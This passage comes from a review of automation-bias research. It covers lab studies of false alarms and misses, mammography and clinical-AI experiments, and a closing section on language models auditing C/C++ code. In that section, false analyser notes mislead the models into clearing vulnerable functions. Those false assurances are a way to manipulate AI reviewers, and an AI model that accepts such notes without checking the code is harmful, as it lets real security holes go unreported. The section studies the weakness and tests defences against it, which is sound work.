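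An experiment on this has to control the filter's miss rate and false alarm rate separately, which is difficult because changing the false alarm rate also changes how likely an unflagged item is to be real. Suppose half of all items are real events and the filter catches 90% of them. If its false alarm rate is 10%, then 10% of the unflagged items are real. If the false alarm rate rises to 40%, the filter still catches 90% of real events, but it leaves fewer harmless items unflagged, so about 14% of the unflagged items are real. People would then be right to rely a little less on the absence of a flag. This effect is negligible when events are as rare as bank fraud, but in many laboratory tasks half the items are real events.

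In the report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), published as a journal article the following year, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley avoided the problem by using aids that made only one kind of error. Thirty-two students steered with a joystick while checking whether a deliberately hard-to-read gauge was outside a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. After practice, each student did 80 trials, and the gauge went out of range in 40. A synthesised voice warned three of the four groups, and students with an unreliable aid knew which kind of error it would make.

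| Aid | Real failures flagged, of 40 | False alarms in 40 normal trials | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 |

The last column is *d′*, a measure of how well people told real failures from normal readings, where zero means they were guessing. Both unreliable aids were right on 60% of trials, but students with the aid prone to false alarms did clearly worse than those with the aid prone to misses, and worse than students with no aid. Students with the aid prone to misses did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

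Dixon and colleagues tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance by measuring steering errors in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. An aid that never misses a failure gives people no reason to watch the gauge while the aid is silent. If false alarms reduced only compliance, students with the false-alarm aid should therefore have steered as well as those with the perfect one. They steered much worse, with an average error of 243, against 131 or less in the groups with a perfect aid or none. The group with the aid prone to misses averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243. The researchers concluded that students with the false-alarm aid no longer relied on its silence and were looking at the gauge.

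The students may well have been looking at the gauge, but they might have been preparing to judge whether an alarm was false, with no loss of confidence in the aid's silence. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student expecting an alarm within seconds might start reading the gauge early. The students' button presses also fit this explanation, since they accepted the aid's correct silences 92% of the time, almost the same as students with the perfect aid (93%).

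An eye-tracking experiment gives some evidence that false alarms draw attention away from other work. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2006), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. They reported that frequent false alarms shifted people's gaze towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks, although the experiment was too small for strong claims.

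In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested aids that gave false alarms and also missed targets. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine numbers, each on screen for two seconds. Half the grids contained one. A red cue before a grid meant "threat" and a green cue meant "no threat". In two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, while red cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. The other two groups had the red and green rates swapped. Each student also did some trials without cues, so the researchers could measure how far a cue moved the student's threshold for reporting a target.

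The accuracy of green cues did not significantly affect how students responded to red ones, but the accuracy of red cues strongly affected how they responded to green ones. Students relied on the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but ignored them when red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though the green cues were equally accurate in both cases. Every trial had a cue before the picture, so nobody was waiting for an alarm and the explanation from preparation doesn't apply. This makes the experiment the cleaner evidence that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

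The finding that misses do not affect compliance is weaker, because it is a null result from 30 people. Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, found that false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance. Each kind of error had a large effect on the response that Meyer's theory predicts and a small but significant effect on the other. A study with 15 people per group could easily fail to detect an effect that small.

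Researchers have not settled why false alarms have the wider effect. People may notice them more, since a false alarm interrupts someone and a miss can pass unobserved, but the asymmetry remained when Wiczorek and colleagues showed students a visible cue on every trial and told them after each one whether they had been right. They suggest that people may instead fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, and so stop trusting an all-clear as soon as they have any reason to doubt the system. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, reports an experiment on how the type of error matters when people use an imperfect aid to avoid drone collisions.

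Lower reliance can be good for screening, since a reviewer who can see the unflagged items may check more of them. Her other work then suffers, as the students' steering did. An analyst who sees only flagged items can respond to doubts about the system only by complying less with its flags.

### When an aid is worse than none

Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group would have done better without an aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled results from 20 studies and estimated that people with an aid tended to perform worse than people without one when the aid's reliability was below about 70%.

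The experiments described above fit this estimate reasonably well. The aids that were right 60% of the time harmed performance, and the flight monitor, which was right on 88% of events, improved the total score. However, aids above the estimated threshold don't always help much. The two weaker aids that Wiczorek and colleagues tested were right about 81% of the time, calculated from the cue accuracies they report. Students using them did better than in their first unaided block, but by the last block they did no better than they had just done without cues.

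In that experiment, the students would have done best to ignore the pictures and copy the cues. The weaker aids had a d′ of 1.93 on their own, while students using them reached 1.64 and then 1.46. The better aids had a d′ of 3.03, while students using them reached 2.05 and 2.39. The students used the aids too little, even though they lost points towards a prize when they made mistakes. This result is hard to explain with a theory that people naturally over-trust software.

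The 70% figure is little help in choosing a filter for rare events. Reliability here means the share of all decisions that are right, and in most screening nearly all the items are harmless. The hypothetical bank's filter was right about 99% of the time, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time. A better test is to compare miss rates with and without the software, as in the previous section's formula.

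### Rare targets without any software

People miss rare things even when no software is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. One explanation is that people learn to give up sooner when they almost never find anything. Another is that they come to expect nothing and demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

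A filter changes how rare the targets are. At the invented bank, one in 500 scored transfers was stolen, but only about one in 2,000 of the unflagged transfers was. An analyst reading the unflagged transfers might therefore miss more of the stolen ones because she found so few, whatever she thought of the filter. Stolen transfers are more common among the flagged ones, so she might miss fewer there, which could produce an offset like the one Bernstein and colleagues assumed for radiologists.

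The low-prevalence effect also complicates the best-known result in this field. In the flight experiment, the unaided students had to find all 100 events themselves. The students with a monitor had to find only six, about one every 11 minutes, because the monitor announced the rest or gave an instruction. Some of the gap between the 3% and 41% miss rates may come from that rarity rather than from deferring to a computer. To separate the two, a researcher would need a third group with no monitor and only six events to find. If that group also missed about 40%, it would mean the monitor increased misses only by making unannounced events rare, whereas a miss rate of 3% would mean nearly all of the gap came from having the monitor.

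The best fix depends on why reviewers miss events. Persuading them to distrust the software might help if they defer to it, but it won't help much if they miss events because events are rare. In that case, adding known test cases to increase how often events appear might help.

### Complacency or sensible looking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both omission and commission errors to how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from the automated one. They may stop looking at the instruments, or look without properly taking in what is there. On this account the errors are real failings, and experts make them as well as novices.

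Moray (2003), in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour*, argued that a missed event does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, and it makes sense to look less often at the one that rarely needs attention. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss events that begin and end between looks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and find that they looked less often.

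In the flight experiment, the flights lasted 4,000 seconds in total, and the monitor failed to announce four gauge events, each lasting ten seconds. A glance at the gauges at a random moment would therefore catch an unannounced event about one time in 100. Without the monitor, there were 78 gauge events to find, and a glance would catch one about one time in five. Looking at the gauges takes attention from steering. If missing an event is as bad as the steering lost to, say, 20 glances, a student without the monitor should watch the gauges closely, but a student with it should rarely check them for unannounced events. If a miss is as bad as the steering lost to 200 glances, both should watch closely. Skitka does not specify how bad a miss is relative to poor steering, so it is unclear how often the students should have looked.

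Wickens and Dixon's review tends to support Moray's side. Imperfect aids affected performance more when people had a lot to do, while performance on their other tasks stayed fairly good. One would expect this if people were choosing to rely on the aid to protect the rest of their work.

But some of the evidence does look like complacency. The aided students did not steer significantly better than the unaided students, as they should have if they had stopped watching the gauges in order to steer. They also reported putting in as much effort. So paying less attention to the gauges seems to have given them no benefit that the experiment could measure.

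The commission errors are even harder to defend as sensible. To avoid an omission error, a student has to look at a gauge at the right moment, with no warning of when that is. When an instruction is wrong, the student knows when to look, and one glance at the gauge would expose the error. The monitor issued about 94 instructions, six of them wrong, so checking them all would have taken roughly 16 glances for each error avoided, against about 100 for an unannounced gauge event. Students still followed almost two-thirds of the wrong instructions. This could also be rational if avoiding an error was worth less than 16 glances, but then it is odd that the unaided students watched the gauges as carefully as they did.

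*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* responds to Moray's challenge by calculating the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and comparing it with earlier experimental data. The results do not fully support either side. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, as the complacency account predicts. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency caused by good performance should make monitoring worse. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, which weakens the simple argument that people should check a reliable aid less often.

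A simplified version of the problem shows how that last finding can arise. Suppose every gauge event lasts ten seconds and every glance takes the same effort. The best strategy is then to look every ten seconds and catch everything if a glance is worth the effort, and never to look if it isn't. Making the aid more reliable changes nothing until a glance is no longer worth the effort, when the best strategy switches abruptly to never looking. Real tasks are messier, since events vary in length and a second glance may take more effort than the first. The advice to look less often at a reliable source therefore holds for some tasks and not for others, and each experiment needs its own calculation.

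A decisive experiment would pay people a fixed amount for each event caught and each second of good steering, so that the best looking pattern could be calculated. It would also let them learn how often the aid fails and track their eyes. If they looked less often than they should, and the shortfall grew the longer the aid worked well, that would be complacency. If they looked as often as they should and missed only the events that fell between glances, Moray would be right. If they looked at the gauge while it was in the red and did nothing, neither explanation would fit, which would favour Parasuraman and Manzey's idea that people can look without taking things in. If the researchers then doubled the payment for catching an event, people who had been dividing their attention sensibly should look more whenever the extra money made it worthwhile.

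### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

Most of these participants were students who had learned the task that day and could lose only a small bonus. Dixon and colleagues had only eight people in each group, and excluded one participant for unusually poor steering. The pilots' shutdown of a healthy engine suggests that experience does not always prevent commission errors, but they were in a simulator and faced no danger. The next section covers experiments with clinicians, who are more like the reviewers that hospitals employ.

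Failures were also far more common in these experiments than in most working systems. Dixon and colleagues' unreliable aids were wrong on 32 of 80 trials. Students whose aid was prone to misses knew this, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. The flight monitor failed to announce only 6% of events, and students missed 41% of those. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the results are consistent with people watching more closely when they often see the software fail. Reviewers whose filter misses one event a month may therefore be less watchful than any of these students, and may make omission errors at a higher rate than the laboratory figures suggest.

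Laboratory experiments probably also understate the problem of false alarms. In the worst aid that Dixon and colleagues tested, 56% of alarms were real, and the worst red cues in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment were right 75% of the time. At the invented bank, only 13.5% of flags were real. One false cue in four seems to have been enough to stop students from trusting an all-clear. The effect of years of mostly false flags on an analyst is hard to know, and a session of an hour or two can't measure it.

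Students in both of those experiments also learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could soon work out how good the aid was. A bank analyst rarely gets that feedback, so she has to base her trust in the filter on something other than its record, such as what the vendor says or what her colleagues do.

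## Experiments with clinicians when computer advice is wrong or withheld

Unlike the students in the flight simulator, clinicians already know their task well when they start using software. To find out how wrong advice affects them, researchers usually select cases that the software gets wrong from the records of real patients whose diagnosis is known. They then compare the clinicians' decisions with decisions made without the software.

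### Cancers the software had not marked

In a UK trial, 50 readers judged 180 screening cases both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The software did not significantly change the share of cancers they recalled for further tests. But it had missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its misses. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a follow-up with 60 new cases. The researchers included 30 cancers, chosen so that the software missed 20 of them.

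Twenty readers from the original trial judged the new cases with the software's marks in front of them, without being told that the software would do much worse than before. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% in the trial. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see. They then recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software, and this group recalled 68%.

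| Cases | Recalled with software | Recalled without | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% | 0.58 |
| Unmarked cancers (9) | 21% | 46% | 0.31 |
| Cancer-free cases with marks (12) | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |
| Cancer-free cases without marks (18) | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |

The odds of a recall are the number of recalls divided by the number of non-recalls. The last column gives the odds with the software divided by the odds without it, calculated from the reported percentages.

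Readers with software recalled fewer cases of every kind, including the cancers it had marked correctly. In four of the five rows, their odds of recalling a patient were roughly half those of the other group. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, so this general drop could have occurred because the readers with software happened to be more reluctant to recall patients. The drop was largest for unmarked cancers, and only that extra difference suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign of health.

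That extra drop depends on a few doubtful cases. Six experienced readers re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was, and the researchers used their answers to classify six cancers as probably undetectable on an X-ray. Four of those were unmarked. Without these four, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. The difference is still statistically significant, but the odds ratio becomes 0.42, close to those in the other rows. But it isn't obvious that the four cases should be excluded. The percentages imply that readers without the software recalled them more than a third of the time, about three times as often as they recalled unmarked cancer-free cases, so they had apparently noticed something on the films. Readers with the software recalled the same four cancers about one time in 20.

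Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. Every reader in the trial had judged every case with and without the software, so the reanalysis could compare each reader's decisions under both conditions. It ranked the readers by Youden's J and the cancers by how many readers missed them without help. With the software, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The harm affected few readers and few cancers, so an average over the whole trial could easily hide it.

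The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers grouped the readers and the cancers after seeing the data. They also chose the best readers by their unaided scores. Some had probably been lucky and would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to have affected the results much, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to the share of cancers they recalled. Even so, the claim about experts is based on only six readers.

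Experience in the earlier trial had given the readers in the 2004 follow-up good reason to relax about unmarked cases. In the trial's three sets of mammograms, between one in 12 and one in four unmarked cases was a cancer. In the new set it was one in three, but the readers were not warned of the change and few seem to have noticed it. Only ten returned a questionnaire about the new set. Four of them thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

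The harm to a screening system depends on how often the software misses cancers. Readers using the software missed 61% of the 20 cancers it missed, compared with 43% for readers without it. If the software caused the entire 18-point difference, a tool that missed 30% of cancers, as this one did in the trial, would raise the system's overall miss rate by five or six points, and one that missed 10% would raise it by about two. Any cancers that readers found only because of a correct mark would offset this increase, which is another reason an average effect can be near zero.

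### Three routes to an omission error

By 2009, Alberdi and colleagues had described three ways a reader using software might miss a cancer that she would have recalled without it. In "reduced search", she stops before covering the whole film or looks at only part of the evidence. In "explicit diagnostic misuse", she sees the suspicious area but takes the lack of a computer mark as evidence that it is harmless, although the manufacturer meant the marks only to draw attention. With a "raised diagnostic threshold", she also sees the area but requires stronger signs before recalling the patient than she would alone. She might leave a borderline case undecided until the marks appear.

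A reader who distrusts the software can do all of these. Marks take time away from her search even when she thinks they are worthless. In an earlier evaluation, this CAD software averaged about two marks per case, and radiologists tend to want an explanation for each one. Her threshold for recall can also rise simply because the clinic can't recall everyone.

Alberdi and colleagues argue that a reader who is uncertain may use a missing mark as a diagnosis even if she does not trust the software. If the breast tissue is dense and the film is poor, she may have nothing better to rely on. They found signs of this with cancers that were difficult to detect. They also suggest that people may put in less effort when software shares the work, as they often do when a colleague shares it, whatever they think of the colleague.

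The remedy depends on how the wrong advice leads to a miss. Requiring readers to search the whole film would not help a reader who has already found the cancer and dismissed it. Eye tracking can help separate these cases by showing whether the reader ever looked at the cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes an eye-tracking experiment on mammograms that an AI had wrongly cleared. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They fixated less often and for a shorter time on these cases, as expected if they were cutting their search short. But people also look longer at anything they have begun to suspect, so the short looks may result from deciding early that a case is normal.

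In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is, then saw an AI's output and gave a reason if they changed anything. Some who changed a rating said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Confidence that rises without another look at the image could make a wrong all-clear harder to correct. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are weaker evidence than eye movements.

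### When the software openly abstains

Software might mislead clinicians less if it withheld advice that is likely to be wrong, an approach computer scientists call *selective prediction*. They usually test it in simulations, assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction decides exactly as she would if the software did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

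The clinicians completed an online survey that used 45 cases of acute respiratory failure adapted from real records. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are common causes, and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. For each patient, the clinician read the history, test results and chest X-ray, estimated how likely each condition was, and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

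Each clinician first did three cases alone, then six with an AI that scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to mislead them. The second group still saw the AI's other scores for the same patient. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the experiment tests how people respond when an AI abstains, not whether software can tell when to abstain.

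The AI made 135 predictions, three for each patient, and the table covers the 28 that the researchers marked for withholding. The AI was wrong on about 90% of these, so it had usually missed the condition in patients who had it and raised a false alarm in patients who did not. The rows for missed conditions therefore mainly show how clinicians respond to the AI's misses, while the rows for unneeded treatments and wrong diagnoses show how they respond to its false alarms.

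| Clinicians' decisions | Alone | AI's wrong scores shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, where the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Wrong diagnoses, where the condition was absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |

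Having the AI abstain, by showing clinicians a message instead of its score, removed the harm from false alarms but not from misses. When the AI wrongly gave a high score, clinicians gave many more unneeded treatments, and hiding the score brought the rate back to its previous level. When the AI wrongly gave a low score, hiding it made no difference. Clinicians left 41% of conditions untreated when they saw the score and 42% when they saw the message, both significantly higher than the 31% they left untreated when working alone.

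The increase from 31% to 42% is uncertain, partly because everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could explain part of it. Some evidence against this is that clinicians did not leave more conditions untreated later on when the AI's scores were accurate. Jabbour and colleagues had also registered diagnostic accuracy as their outcome in advance, but their main analysis concerns treatment. Abstaining brought diagnostic accuracy back almost to the unaided level, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not significant. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 31% to 53% for the 42% figure.

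Order does not confound the comparison between the two groups with AI, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. When the AI had missed a disease, clinicians left it untreated at practically the same rate whether they saw a wrong score or were told that the score was withheld.

Overall, the clinicians were still more accurate with the AI than without it. On the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% unaided to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with abstentions. Weighting the results by the number of predictions of each kind gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% unaided, 75% with every score shown and 77% with abstentions. Jabbour and colleagues object that accuracy counts missed and unnecessary treatment equally, although leaving these patients untreated may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily.

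### Why clinicians treated less

The clinicians had reason to know that an abstention was not a negative result. Before seeing any abstentions, they had to answer a multiple-choice question about what one meant. They could not continue until they chose the correct answer, which was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. This requirement shows that people can identify the correct answer, but not that they will remember it four cases later or apply it.

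Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean "no disease" anyway. They also suggest *availability bias*, the tendency to judge something as likely because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia has one explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not think hard enough about a second.

An abstention means that the case was not clear in either direction, because the AI would have given a high score to obvious pneumonia and a low score to obviously clear lungs. A clinician might consider only the absence of a high score, and would then treat too little.

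If clinicians had simply read the AI's abstention message as "no disease", they should have made fewer wrong diagnoses and given fewer unneeded treatments than when they worked alone. They made fewer wrong diagnoses (21% against 28%) but gave about as many unneeded treatments (41% against 40%), and the margins of error are too wide to show whether the explanation is right. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI abstained, so the message may have led them to think a case was hard when they otherwise would not have.

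Clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before seemed to handle abstentions better. Their rate of untreated conditions was two percentage points above the unaided level, compared with 13 points for those who had never used one. Perhaps they had learned that such tools are often uncertain. But the experienced users were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference because the groups were too small.

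These clinicians at least knew when the AI had not given a judgment. Many filters show nothing both for items they score as harmless and for items they could not score, so a reviewer cannot tell the two apart.

### Wrong ratings and the reader's experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains some of the largest reported effects of wrong advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The suggested BI-RADS category was correct for the first ten mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

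| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The drops are measured from scores with correct advice, shown in the first column, not from scores without the software. Correct advice may have raised those scores, so part of each drop could be the loss of that help. The direction of a wrong suggestion also matters, because a rating that is too low can leave a cancer undetected, while one that is too high may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

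In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel. On scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion 19 times out of 30 without the AI and seven times out of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers at each level, one unusually suggestible person could account for much of the difference.

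Experience seems to give less protection when the software misses something. In the survey by Jabbour and colleagues, the rate of untreated conditions when the software abstained rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 points among less-trained nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In the UK breast trial, detection of difficult cancers fell most among the best readers. One reason may be that software can only make a reader miss a cancer she would have found alone, and weak readers find few of the difficult ones. A false alarm also gives an expert something specific to inspect and reject, while a missed cancer gives her no such prompt to use her expertise.

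### Time pressure in pathology

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to be reliable. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate alongside. For half of the images in each round, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown.

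The AI's advice reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers then checked whether each estimate reached 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells required for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 aided judgments, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake 29 times and gave up a right answer 38 times. The researchers counted those 38 errors, about 7% of the aided judgments, as automation bias.

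That percentage could be too low or too high. The 560 judgments include images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among images with wrong advice must be higher. But experts often change their answers when they see the same image again. In the UK breast trial, the same reader made different recall decisions with and without the software in about 28% of cases, and Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out random variation. Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a group that did the second round without the AI.

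*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation study with residents, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although some residents might have made the same mistake unaided.

Time pressure did not make the pathologists' reversals more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But they did not test this difference for significance, and it could easily be chance because the errors varied so much and there were only 19 cases on each side.

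The evidence is firmer that hurried experts moved closer to the AI's estimate. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the estimate and 1 means adopting it, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a significant difference. Experts with more years of practice moved less towards the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Moving less helps only when the AI is wrong, and in this experiment its advice improved the average estimate.

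The countdown also differed from the time pressure pathologists normally face. They are usually short of time because they have too many samples, and they can hurry an easy one and spend longer on a hard one. An analyst with a long queue of flags can do the same. The countdown prevented this, so the experiment may not show how people use limited time when they can divide it up themselves.

### Stakes, base rates and long use

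The clinicians in the survey by Jabbour and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on it and received a $50 gift card. No patient became sicker if they left pneumonia untreated. On a ward they might take more care, and they would see the patient again. A doctor who withholds antibiotics in the evening can start them the next morning if the fever rises, so a condition left untreated in a survey is not always a missed event in a hospital. But hospital doctors may have less time for each patient and more interruptions, which could make them rely more on the software.

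Half of the cases in the 2004 mammography follow-up were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. Alberdi and colleagues note that both of their groups read the same cases, so prevalence is unlikely to explain the difference between them. It could still affect the size of the difference. They also cite a study in which mammogram readers' accuracy on a test set had little relation to their accuracy in the clinic. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to study high prevalence directly. They used Swedish mammograms with equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases, and had the original screening radiologists' assessments for comparison.

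The software's errors were also unrealistically common. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in the 2004 follow-up, and Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for almost a third of the later mammograms in their study. Like the students in the laboratory, these clinicians may therefore have been more watchful than people whose software rarely fails.

The experiments were also too short to show the effects of long-term use. Clinicians saw the AI in only six cases in the respiratory survey, and the mammogram readers had ten correct suggestions on which to base their trust. Clinicians who use the same software for years might learn which cancers it tends to miss and search for those. They might also stop searching carefully, since an unmarked mammogram almost never contains a cancer. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians from the week the software arrives and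 slip cases with known answers into their ordinary work.

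## Experiments in which a language model reviews the tool's findings

A bank can now use a language model to review its money-laundering alerts and close the harmless ones, and a software company can use one to sort the warnings from a code scanner. The model may then rely too heavily on the automated filter, as a human reviewer might.

Language models are in one way easier to study than clinicians, because a model can judge the same item under several conditions with no memory of having seen it before. The experiments so far are preprints from 2026 and cover narrow tasks.

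### True and false notes about the same code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested how models that look for security holes use notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. They took 916 pairs of functions from open-source C and C++ projects. Each pair contained a function with a known vulnerability and the same function after its developers fixed it. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, each ending in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

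For each risky operation, the analyser's notes list the checks that protect it and anything the function fails to guarantee. For example, a function that reads entry n of a list should first check that n is not negative. Liu and Gao changed only the notes, not the code. The model saw no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations the fix had touched, only the true notes about other operations, false assurances, or false alarms. A false assurance listed a check that a vulnerable function lacked, and a false alarm reported that a check was missing from a fixed function that had it. The model could refute either by reading the code. One false assurance cited a check on line 12, where the code only returned −1.

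Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be chance. Liu and Gao measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught: true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
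| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances also significantly reduced detection in four of seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and improved it in two.

The drops overstate the harm of believing a false assurance, because the true notes on a vulnerable function include a correct warning about the missing check. Replacing that warning with a false assurance removes help as well as misleading the model. Relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about six points over no notes. That gain was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the lost help could account for around half of the 11-point drop.

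Accuracy also misses some of the effect, because a model that already calls almost every function vulnerable can barely shift further that way when it reads a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards what the note claimed, again compared with true notes. They defined the asymmetry as the shift towards "safe" under false assurances minus the shift towards "vulnerable" under false alarms. They devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, then fixed a hypothesis and tested it on seven new models. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 percentage points, and false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by six. About a third of the asymmetry therefore comes from false alarms making the models more accurate, which is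 harmless.

The models' written answers suggest why. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. An alarm names a check that is supposedly missing, so the model looks at the line and often finds the check there, whereas an assurance gives it nothing to look for. When a separate prompt told deepseek-chat to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, so it could usually spot either kind when it looked. False assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is absent. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, it refuted every false alarm in 48 functions but every false assurance in only 36.

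### Checking each claim in a separate step

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to be sceptical. When Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim "to verify", deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. But they had chosen this wording because it worked best on those same functions. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note helped less in the first test. Printing the cited line of code beside the false note didn't help at all, even though the code contradicted the note.

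Checking the notes in a separate call before the audit worked better. In the first call, the model compared every note with the code and marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it audited the function with the refuted notes listed as contradicted by the code. Liu and Gao chose this method on one set of functions and tested it once on 300 new pairs. For deepseek-chat, detection rose from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances and did not fall when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by five percentage points with true notes, but neither change was significant.

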